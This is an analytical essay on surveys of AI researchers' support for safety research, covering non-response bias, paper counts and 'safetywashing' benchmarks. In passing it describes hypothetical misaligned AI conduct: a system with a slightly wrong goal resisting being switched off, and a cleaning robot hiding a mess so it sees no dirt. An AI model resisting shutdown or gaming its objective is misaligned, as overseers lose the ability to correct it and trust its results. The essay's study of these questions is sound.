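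Russell's argument doesn't depend on such an urge, because a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist being switched off. So the disagreement is about whether engineers will notice such failures while they can still correct them. Jet engines fail one at a time on test stands, and engineers can improve the next one. If AI fails in the same way, LeCun's approach should work and most alignment research can wait until the systems it concerns exist, but waiting is a bad plan if a single failure could be irreversible.

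Other sceptics doubt that the systems in question will be built at all. One of Field's respondents wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another said that large language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Only 27% of Field's sample thought that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. In a separate survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. These answers are at least a year old, and the systems have improved a good deal since. But a researcher who still holds this view can reasonably give alignment low priority without being indifferent to safety.

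Other critics, who put present harms first, think that AI is already dangerous and that safety research focuses on the wrong dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves argue that the field has favoured speculative, long-term risks over immediate ones that fall more heavily on some people than on others. They also find the usual idea of alignment too narrow, because it leaves out questions such as who controls the technology and who profits from it. They would rather see researchers and policymakers work on harms that already worry the public. One of Field's respondents said more bluntly that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI.

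Work on present harms easily passes Hamming's test. Researchers can measure whether a hiring tool rejects more women, change the tool and measure again, whereas nobody can yet run that experiment on a system more capable than its makers. Critics have a weaker case when they say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed different headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Warnings of catastrophe made readers more afraid of catastrophe, but present problems still worried them more. The participants were members of the public, however, who can worry about both at once. Research posts and grants are more limited, and a doctoral student who spends four years on alignment can't spend those years on discrimination.

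This group of critics matters more than LeCun's for interpreting the 70% majority. ESPAI's definition of safety research is broad enough to include much of the work these critics want, so they can answer "much more" to the priority question while hoping that fewer people work on alignment.

### Academics and frontier laboratories

Attitudes also seem to depend on where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research and then build ever better successors. Seven worked at frontier companies (those building the most capable models), four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

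All the interviewees at frontier companies had thought about these scenarios and discussed them regularly at work, with encouragement from management. The academics had often given them little thought, and one doctoral student said that most AI researchers don't even think about the problem. Field and colleagues had looked for people with an interest in the subject, through papers, workshops and personal recommendations, so a random sample of professors would presumably have thought about it even less.

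The interviewees explained the divide in different ways. A former frontier-lab researcher said that people inside the companies had watched progress firsthand and seen earlier objections turn out false. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for these companies, and that companies dependent on investors have reasons to exaggerate what their systems will do. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which people who don't criticise seem uninformed. These explanations could all be true, so better information alone may not account for the views of people inside the companies.

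The staff of a handful of frontier laboratories, where worries about AI's risks are an ordinary topic of conversation, are unusual even within industry. Most companies that employ machine learning researchers don't build frontier models. In Field's 2025 survey, the industry group was slightly more inclined than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale, although only about one respondent in six worked in industry. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that in academic circles, someone who raises these worries risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher in that position can safely tick "more" on an anonymous survey, but would have to think harder before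 putting alignment in the title of a thesis.

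## How far the answers speak for the whole field

The survey percentages describe only the researchers who answered, and most of those invited didn't. The response rate was 15% in the 2023 round of ESPAI. Grace and colleagues give 17% for 2022 in the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025, and Zhang and colleagues' response rate in 2019 was also about 17%. Portfolio's figures for 2024 work out to about 10%.

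The London team's survey had a lower response rate, which O'Donovan and colleagues put at 7.6% and AI Impacts at 4%. With 4,260 answers in the analysis, the first figure implies about 56,000 invitations and the second more than 100,000. The two presumably count invitations differently, for example by including or leaving out emails that never arrived. AI Impacts also objects that the London team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and reported no effort to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, but the London response rate is low by either count. Anyone who dismisses the 70% because few people replied therefore can't rely on the London finding that only 3.4% named existential risk.

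Response rates like these are ordinary for large surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A survey of life scientists got 15.7%. But a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be biased, so it matters why people didn't respond.

### Whether concerned researchers answered more often

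Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on an online forum. A reader called lilly objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about AI's risks and may not have opened the survey. Lilly argued that they would have answered differently from those who did. Lilly added that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and that a computer science professor with experience of surveys thought the results didn't match what colleagues said. Grace asked why impressions like that would be a less biased source. The question is fair, because a professor's colleagues are a small, non-random sample.

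Her main defence is that people knew little about the survey when they decided whether to take it. AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. The email did include links to earlier rounds and some of the team's names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have worked out more. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on existential risk from AI. Whichever logos she used, between 8% and 9% of people replied before reminders raised the total. AI Impacts admits that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email.

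Payment should also weaken the link between researchers' opinions and whether they respond, because someone who answers for the money doesn't need to care about AI risk. AI Impacts paid $50 for about 16 minutes' work, and in its trial the group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate. But $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer, so payment may also skew the sample towards students.

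Lilly suggested inviting fewer people and offering each $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe, and the drop may well have been noise. The idea is still sound, and AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that it could pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. If a much larger payment brought in reluctant researchers and they answered like everyone else, that would be good evidence against a large bias.

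About 95% of respondents to the 2023 survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if everyone who left early or skipped the priority question had opposed more safety research, support would still have been about 64%. Grace and colleagues report that only 536 of the 738 respondents to the 2022 survey, or 73%, finished. The same worst-case assumption would lower that year's support to about half. People also abandon surveys because they are bored or busy, so the worst case is very unlikely.

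The journal version also shows that only 167 people answered the priority question in 2016 and only 263 in 2022. The margins of error are therefore 7.6 and 5.6 points, wider than the total number of respondents in each round would suggest. The paper gives 68% for 2022, one point below AI Impacts' own comparison. That means a rise of 19 points since 2016, with a margin of error of about 9.5 points, so chance still can't plausibly explain it.

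Grace's best evidence comes from people who had barely thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest answers were "very little" and "a little" (the topic had come up in conversation a few times). Among people who chose either, the median probability given for human extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Someone who has hardly thought about AI risk is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it, so an excess of worried researchers can't explain why the median is as high as 5%.

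This check applies to the extinction question but not to the priority question. Grace and colleagues break down the extinction estimates and the expected outcomes of advanced AI by how much respondents had already thought about the subject, but not the answers about safety research. People who had hardly considered the subject might well choose "about the same" because they don't know how much safety research there is. The team has put the anonymised answers online, so anyone could do this breakdown.

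Only 10.3% of respondents to the same survey said they had given the social impacts "a great deal" of thought, and most safety specialists would presumably put themselves in that group. If the group made up the same share of those who answered the priority question, and all of its members wanted more safety research, support among the rest would still be about 67%.

Some researchers refuse because of their views, as Dietterich did in 2023. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take the survey a link where they could explain why, but only twelve used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what they thought such surveys lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". A tiny informal poll suggested that 10% of non-respondents might have declined for reasons like these. If all of these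 people opposed more safety research and the other non-respondents thought like the respondents, support in 2023 would have been 64% instead of 70%. The first assumption is pessimistic, because a researcher who worries about systemic problems could easily want more safety research under ESPAI's broad definition.

A handful of enthusiasts also wrote to AI Impacts to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation.

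### How strong the bias would have to be

We can work out how much more often supporters must have replied for the majority to disappear. Let *T* be the true share of supporters among everyone invited, and let *k* be how many times as likely they were to respond as other people. The share of supporters among respondents is then

*kT* / (*kT* + 1 − *T*).

In 2023, 70% of respondents expressed support. If true support was 50%, supporters must have been about 2.3 times as likely to reply as everyone else (0.70/0.30). With an overall response rate of 15%, about 21% of supporters and 9% of everyone else would have replied, and support among non-respondents would have been about 46%.

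| Supporters' likelihood of responding, relative to others | True support | Support among non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70% | 70% |
| 1.5 times | 61% | 59% |
| 2 times | 54% | 51% |
| 2.3 times | 50% | 46% |
| 3 times | 44% | 39% |

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar calculation in reply to lilly, using the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad. He thought it implausible that people with that level of concern were three times as likely to respond as others, and said he would be surprised if they were even twice as likely, because recipients knew only that the survey was about progress in AI. If such an indirect connection doubled the response rate, he argued, many other loosely related traits should have effects just as large, and they can't all be the main influence on whether someone responds. He expected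 a factor nearer 1.5, roughly the size of the largest differences that Grace and colleagues had measured between groups.

For those measurements, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as invited researchers overall. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for authors with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia.

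Christiano's figure of 1.5 is slightly too low for industry. Industry researchers responded at 0.61 times the overall rate, but that rate includes them, so everyone else must have been more than 1/0.61, or 1.6, times as likely to respond. If a quarter of the invited authors worked in industry, which is only a guess, the factor would be about 1.9. If supporters were 1.6 to 1.9 times as likely to respond as non-supporters, true support would be between 56% and 59%. A bias as large as the biggest one measured would therefore still leave a majority, though a small one.

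Working in industry probably has a bigger effect on whether researchers answer the survey than their opinion of safety research does. Salary and working hours directly affect whether someone will spend 16 minutes on a survey for $50. An opinion about safety research matters only if the person guesses that the survey is about AI's risks. True support in 2023 therefore seems more likely to have been between 60% and 70% than near 50%, though nobody has directly measured how much opinion affects who responds.

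Having too few industry researchers in the sample changes the result only slightly. Suppose again that a quarter of the invited authors worked in industry. If they responded at 61% of the overall rate, they would make up about 15% of respondents. If only half of them wanted more safety research, about 74% of the other respondents would have to want it to produce the observed 70%. Weighting industry researchers as a quarter of the sample would then lower total support to about 68%.

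Correcting for other groups might not lower the level of concern. Respondents who were undergraduates in Asia gave a median extinction risk of 10%, twice the figure for Europe and North America, so including more of them would probably raise it. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of the sample. Joshua Blake, another commenter on the forum, wanted the team to weight the answers for differences like these, though he expected the effect to be small. Weighting can't correct for differences within a group, such as concerned professors replying more often than unconcerned ones.

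Senior people are also underrepresented in the survey. Authors with many citations responded less often, and half of the respondents had worked in their main area of AI for five years or less. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes, but it could still affect answers to the priority question. Senior researchers are a small share of any list of authors, so more responses from them could hardly change the 70% much. However, they supervise students and decide whom to hire, so their views could strongly influence what the field works on.

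Non-response bias is also less of a problem for comparisons over time, as long as it stays about the same. It could explain the whole rise between 2016 and 2022 only if *k* had more than doubled between the two rounds. But an increase of only 10% in *k* would produce the two-point rise from 2023 to 2024, and the response rate fell from 15% to about 10% between those rounds.

### Different concerns behind the same answer

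Even a perfect sample would not show which work supporters want, because ESPAI's definition of AI safety research covers everything from biased hiring software to human extinction. People who all answer "more" would probably disagree about who should get grants.

A newer poll gives some idea of how divided such a majority might be. Playtech reports that 37.9% of the 103 researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll thought misuse by people would be the greatest AI risk over the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as concentrated power and weaker institutions, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. Most people in each group could sincerely ask for more safety research, but no group is a majority. With so few respondents, these shares could be off by eight or nine points, though that would hardly change how divided the respondents are.

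The 2023 experiment with two definitions doesn't settle this. It was large enough to show that adding the example about bias had at most a small effect, of about 0.14 standard deviations. But respondents may have paid little attention to the examples and responded to the words "AI safety research", which most of them had come across before. In that case the 70% measures how researchers feel about a label, and each of them could have a different idea of what it covers. AI Impacts could find out by asking about bias, robustness and alignment separately.

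Answers of "more" are also hard to compare over time, because they are relative to the current level of safety research, which keeps changing. Suppose a field has ten researchers, who think that safety should get 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 15% of AI research. If it gets 2%, seven of the ten will answer "more". If its share grows to 5% and nobody changes their mind, only four will. Seven would answer "more" again only if three of the others had come to want more than 5%.

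Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences has grown since 2019, while the share of survey respondents who want more safety research has stayed at about 70%. If respondents know roughly how much safety research there is, the amount they want has probably risen too, which the steady survey figure doesn't show. Wanting more would be reasonable, since more capable and widely used systems may need more safety work.

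The flat line could have other explanations. Most supporters may have wanted far more safety research from the start, and the growth so far may not have reached the level they had in mind. But then some of them should have moved from "much more" to "more" as the gap narrowed, and the share choosing "much more" has stayed at around a third. Respondents may also not have noticed the growth. The surveys can't distinguish unnoticed growth from a real rise in the level researchers want, because AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents how much safety research they think there is or how much they want.

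### What has changed since December 2024

The public argument about AI has changed a good deal since the latest ESPAI round in December 2024. A series of AI incidents occurred in mid-2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also describes the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who spoke of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Support for safety research hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out in between, so it may not have changed since 2024 either. But researchers may react differently to accidents than to a successful product like ChatGPT.

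ESPAI is also a poor guide to opinion inside the frontier companies. AI Impacts invites only people who have published at the survey's six venues, so it misses engineers who build frontier models without publishing. Among those invited, industry researchers reply less often. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. The frontier company staff whom Field and colleagues interviewed discussed AI's risks regularly, but most industry researchers work outside those companies.

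More recently, Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms*, reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if risks outpace human oversight. We can't tell from the letter how many of their colleagues read it and decided not to sign. It also concerns the pace of development, and many ESPAI respondents wanted more safety research without wanting a slowdown.

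No large survey of researchers seems to have come out since the incidents. The nearest thing to one is the Cybernews poll, whose respondents had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including papers that hadn't been peer reviewed. According to Playtech, 43.7% were in Europe, 26.2% in Asia and 21.4% in North America. 39.2% wanted frontier development to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

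The first two groups add up to 54.9%, so this is almost certainly the poll that Sandle describes. The margin of error is nearly ten points, so even that majority is uncertain. The published accounts don't mention a question on how much priority safety research should get. If Cybernews had asked one, its sample of 103 would have been too small to detect a difference of less than about nine points from the 72% in ESPAI.

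One of its results is similar to those of the older surveys. Alliancy reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In 2023, 41% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave at least that chance to human extinction or a similar loss of power within 100 years. "Catastrophe" is broader than "extinction", and both the samples and the questions differed, so the similarity is only weak evidence that researchers haven't become much more fearful.

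Larger polls since the incidents have surveyed the public. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* describes one that the polling company Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, with more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. In each country, between 45% and 51% of respondents thought that AI was already advanced enough and that developers should pause work on more powerful systems. Their answers can't stand in for those of machine learning researchers.

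A new survey of researchers could be much smaller. Around 500 answers to the priority question would be enough to detect a five-point change since 2024. At that year's response rate, AI Impacts would have to invite about 5,000 people to get that many.

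## How much safety research gets done

ETO counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that safety research grew by 312% over that period, but the rest of AI research grew too, so the share stayed small. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A few famous papers could account for much of that difference, but safety research doesn't seem to go unread.

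### How a classifier recognises a safety paper

ETO trained a program to pick out the articles about safety from two million AI articles. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This covers alignment, unwanted bias, explainability, and robustness to noisy or hostile inputs. It leaves out most research on privacy, and policy papers are less likely to qualify.

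According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff began building the classifier by reading the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelling each as safety research or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of the same articles, and their labels matched the staff's only 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which look for keywords, and used them to roughly label thousands of articles that nobody had read. They trained a statistical model on these rough labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in ETO's database.

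In a test on articles that staff had labelled, 73% of those the model flagged as safety research were safety research (its precision), and it found 80% of the safety articles (its recall). If the same rates held for the whole database, about 33,000 of the 45,000 articles it flagged would be correct, and it would have missed about 8,000 others. The true total would then be about 41,000, close to the model's count. However, ETO took some of the labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety papers are rarer in the full database, and a larger share of a classifier's flags is usually wrong when its target is rare, so the true total could be lower.

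In 2026, ETO updated its data to cover 2019 to 2024. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* doesn't give a new figure for safety's share of AI research, but we estimate that it is a little under 3%. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO also counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about two million AI articles.

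Some of the apparent rise from 2% may come from changes in ETO's data. In the earlier edition, about 13,500 articles had American authors (30% of about 45,000). American output was rising, so that number should have grown when ETO dropped 2018 and added 2024, but it fell. ETO had revised how it identifies authors' institutions between editions.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

Safety research has grown much faster at the conferences where ESPAI respondents publish. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives yearly figures for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS:

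| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

In 2022, about seven in ten ESPAI respondents wanted more safety research, but only one in a hundred accepted papers was about safety. The share of accepted papers about safety then grew about sixfold by 2025, while support for more safety research hardly changed, at least until the end of 2024. That support may have been necessary for the growth, but it can't explain its timing.

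A second count found almost the same trend. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten venues, including AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on the ethics of AI. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook research on AI ethics for the first time. But both counts used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into nearly the same four categories, so they probably share some mistakes.

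Most of the growth seems to have come from researchers without links to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders, which matters more for uptake than the total does. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also checked papers for links to a list of these groups. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available had one, or 16%. The paper estimates that its check misses about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would hardly change the result.

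These researchers mostly take up the parts of safety that resemble other machine learning research. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are about interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Only nine are about control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its operators, and 34 are about scheming and deception. Much of the work on these last two topics may appear outside the main conferences, in workshop papers, preprints or company reports, which these counts leave out.

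Accepted papers are also an imperfect measure of what researchers choose to work on, because reviewers decide which papers are accepted. Suppose 10% of submissions are about safety, and reviewers accept 20% of those but 25% of submissions overall. Safety's share of accepted papers would then be 8%. Submission counts would avoid this problem, but conferences don't divide submissions in a way that isolates safety. In 2025, for example, authors submitting to ICLR could choose a subject area that combined alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations. A total for that area would combine kinds of research that both paper counts try to separate.

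AAAI had a special track on safe and robust AI at its 2023 conference and one on AI alignment in 2025. This shows that the organisers expected enough submissions to fill a track. It's weaker evidence that more people took up the subject, because the special tracks may have drawn papers that would otherwise have gone to the main one.

### Why the counts differ

Silva's definition of safety is much narrower than ETO's. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and excludes most work on bias and reliability. The table shows how the same paper would be classified under three definitions.

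| Subject of the paper | ESPAI | ETO | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping an image classifier cope with blurry photos | Safety only if that is the main aim | Safety | Reliability |
| Reducing social bias in a chatbot | Safety | Safety | Usually ethics |
| How a small neural network represents ideas | Safety only if that is the main aim | Usually safety | Safety |
| Policy on the public benefits of AI | Safety | Usually not safety | Usually ethics |

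The choice of definition can change a count by a factor of three or more. For *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched conference papers for 114 keywords related to safety and 102 related to ethics, then had a language model check the matches. Silva found 1,882 of their safety papers in the ten-venue collection, but only 27% of these counted as safety under Silva's definition. Another 31% counted as reliability and 32% as general machine learning, including papers that use words such as "conservative" in a purely technical sense.

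*RAFT* (2021), a set of tests for programs that classify text, uses an even stricter definition. One test is to find research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A paper doesn't qualify if its authors would probably have written it even if they weren't concerned about the safety of transformative AI. This would exclude an interpretability paper written out of curiosity, even if safety researchers use its results. The definition is also hard to apply from an abstract, since authors often leave out why they chose a topic.

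Silva's narrow definition gives a higher share than ETO's broad one mainly because they divide by different totals. ETO's total includes AI articles from every discipline, such as those by hospital teams that train models to read X-rays, who would rarely submit to ICML. ETO's 2% also covers years before most of the growth at the conferences.

Silva's safety category is too narrow for comparison with the survey majority, because ESPAI's definition of safety research includes much of the work on bias. In 2025, the ten venues accepted 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers, together about 12% of all papers, not counting any work on reliability. A respondent who cares mainly about discrimination and asks for "more" therefore wants more of something the field already does a fair amount of. Growth in Silva's safety category would probably do little for this respondent, since only 11% of safety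 abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts.

### Can ordinary research pass as safety research?

Both conference counts rely on titles and abstracts, so authors could raise the numbers by describing their usual work as safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far common safety benchmarks let researchers present improvements in capability as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

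They first scored 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and medical knowledge. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

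| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 78.7% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Social bias | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% |
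| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks behave much like capability benchmarks. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, then report that the model had become safer. Ren and colleagues found this problem in about half of the benchmarks they tested.

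Reasonable measures can mislead, as with calibration, which means giving probabilities that match how often one is right. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the calibration error to *c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the confidence. It gives 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model wrongly appears better calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

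Ordinary work may come to count as safety research in several ways. Other researchers may accept a paper as safety research because a well-known safety team wrote it. Companies may call ordinary work safety research because they want to look responsible, and applicants may adapt their proposals to what funders like. None of this requires dishonesty, since a researcher who improves a model's accuracy can sincerely believe that fewer mistakes make it safer.

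One reply is that work can improve both safety and capability. Better brakes let people drive faster, but designing them is still safety work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. ESPAI's definition is stricter and excludes work on problems that a larger model would have solved anyway, whatever the researcher intended.

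We also can't tell from a benchmark's correlation across many models whether a particular paper is relabelled. A team can keep the model fixed, change only the training method and use the Brier score to see whether calibration improves. Ren and colleagues accept this use as legitimate but argue that people drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example is Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of BBQ as a safety measure even though BBQ's creators had intended that part only for comparison.

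*The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a summary of the Ren study, limits its claim to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, and excludes tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. It also warns that the correlations can change as models improve, as happened with TruthfulQA.

Newer evidence suggests that safety benchmarks don't all measure general capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models differently. For refusal and bias, the correlations between benchmarks were frequently near or below zero. If these benchmarks all measured general capability, their rankings should have agreed much better. But the disagreement also makes it harder to know what an improvement on any one of them means.

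The relabelling argument applies to only part of the conference count. Ren and colleagues didn't test interpretability, the largest category, because it lacked well-established benchmarks. Training for alignment and methods of supervising advanced AI are the categories closest to the areas where they found high correlations, and together they make up about 27% of the safety papers since 2019. Some work on robustness may have the same problem. Even if half of the safety papers in 2026 were relabelled, the rest would still make up about 4% of accepted papers, more than ten times the share of safety papers in 2019.

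### Approval and uptake compared

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 70 want more safety research and two do it. If one supporter in twenty switched to safety research, the number doing it would roughly triple, from two to five or six, and about 65 of the 70 supporters would still be working on something else. A supporter who thinks 5% of the field should work on safety wants only three more people to switch, and there may be good reasons for that supporter not to be one of them.

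The example wrongly treats 2% of papers as 2% of researchers. If 100 researchers write ten papers each and 2% are about safety, those 20 papers could come from two specialists or from 20 people who wrote one each. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 15% of respondents said they had worked on AI safety, while safety made up 0.3% of that year's papers at the three conferences. The survey defined safety broadly and respondents may have counted old projects, but the share of researchers who had tried safety work was probably still far higher than safety's share of papers.

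Counting staff can understate how much safety research gets done. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time workers at organisations that focus on safety or contribute significantly to it, so it could easily miss a professor elsewhere who supervises one safety project.

The surveys and the paper counts also cover different populations. The 70% comes from the minority of authors at six venues who replied, while the 2% comes from English-language AI articles by anyone. The yearly conference figures cover only three of the six venues. So subtracting one percentage from another doesn't give the share of researchers who don't act on their views.

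Even with perfect data, a gap between approval and uptake wouldn't show that supporters are insincere. Safety research is partly a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Suppose a project gives each of the 100 researchers a benefit worth 1, but the person who does it loses time and citations worth 10. The benefits total 100, but that person ends up 9 worse off. In general, if *N* people each gain *b* and the contributor loses *c*, the project is worthwhile for the group when *Nb* > *c*, but for the contributor only when *b* > *c*. When *b* is between *c*/*N* and *c*, everyone can sincerely want the work done while nobody has a selfish reason to do it. Some researchers still do it because they also care about other people and enjoy some of the work.

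Better evidence of inconsistency would come from situations where supporters can't leave it to others to contribute, or where helping requires them to give up almost nothing. A survey could ask whether they would accept a rule that moved 3% of everyone's research funding, including their own, to safety. Supporters who want more safety research but don't want to pay for it alone should like this rule. If most refused, it would suggest that they wanted more only if they didn't have to help pay for it, although some might just distrust whoever ran the scheme.

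An experimenter could also test supporters as reviewers by giving them two versions of the same paper, one presented as safety research and one as ordinary machine learning. If they consistently scored the safety version lower, their reviewing would contradict their answer to the survey.

AI Impacts could also ask respondents for permission to match their answers to the papers they publish later, which can't be done with the anonymised data it has released. Supporters should be more likely than other respondents to write a safety paper within a few years, even if most never do. With as many answers as the priority question received in 2023, a difference between 8% of supporters and 4% of the rest would be detectable.

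## Whether endorsement by eminent scientists made alignment respectable

Fear for their reputations may be one reason why so many researchers approve of safety research but so few do it. People who favour this explanation often credit eminent scientists with reducing that fear. They argue that alignment was once a marginal subject, and that a young machine learning researcher who took it up risked looking like a crank. In their account, some of the field's most respected members then announced that the danger was serious, and their standing made it safe for others to study alignment.

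The endorsements are public and dated, so they are easy to confirm. It's much harder to show that they made alignment respectable, because the scientists who spoke out were often reacting to new AI systems that everyone else in the field could see too.

### The endorsements from 2014 to 2026

Stuart Russell published "Of Myths and Moonshine" in November 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's ideas. AI Impacts has based its alignment questions on the essay since 2016, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* links to the full version. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day of reading the remark. Russell used the episode to warn readers not to rely on an eminent scientist's assurance that something can't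 happen. He also argued that alignment is part of AI itself, much as containment is part of fusion research.

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all signed, three years before they won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. So did Thomas Dietterich, who later declined to take ESPAI because of what he saw as its existential-risk perspective. The letter's text doesn't mention extinction, and almost anyone in the field could support what it asked for, including people who later dismissed warnings of catastrophe.

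Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. They described five kinds of accident, using a cleaning robot as their example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any dirt. For each problem, they suggested approaches and experiments that a machine learning researcher could start on. The six weren't yet famous, so if the paper made AI safety more respectable, it was probably because it made the subject look like ordinary machine learning.

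The best-known endorsements came in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Russell signed it. Hinton didn't, but on 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the paper that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was thirty to fifty years away or more.

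On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

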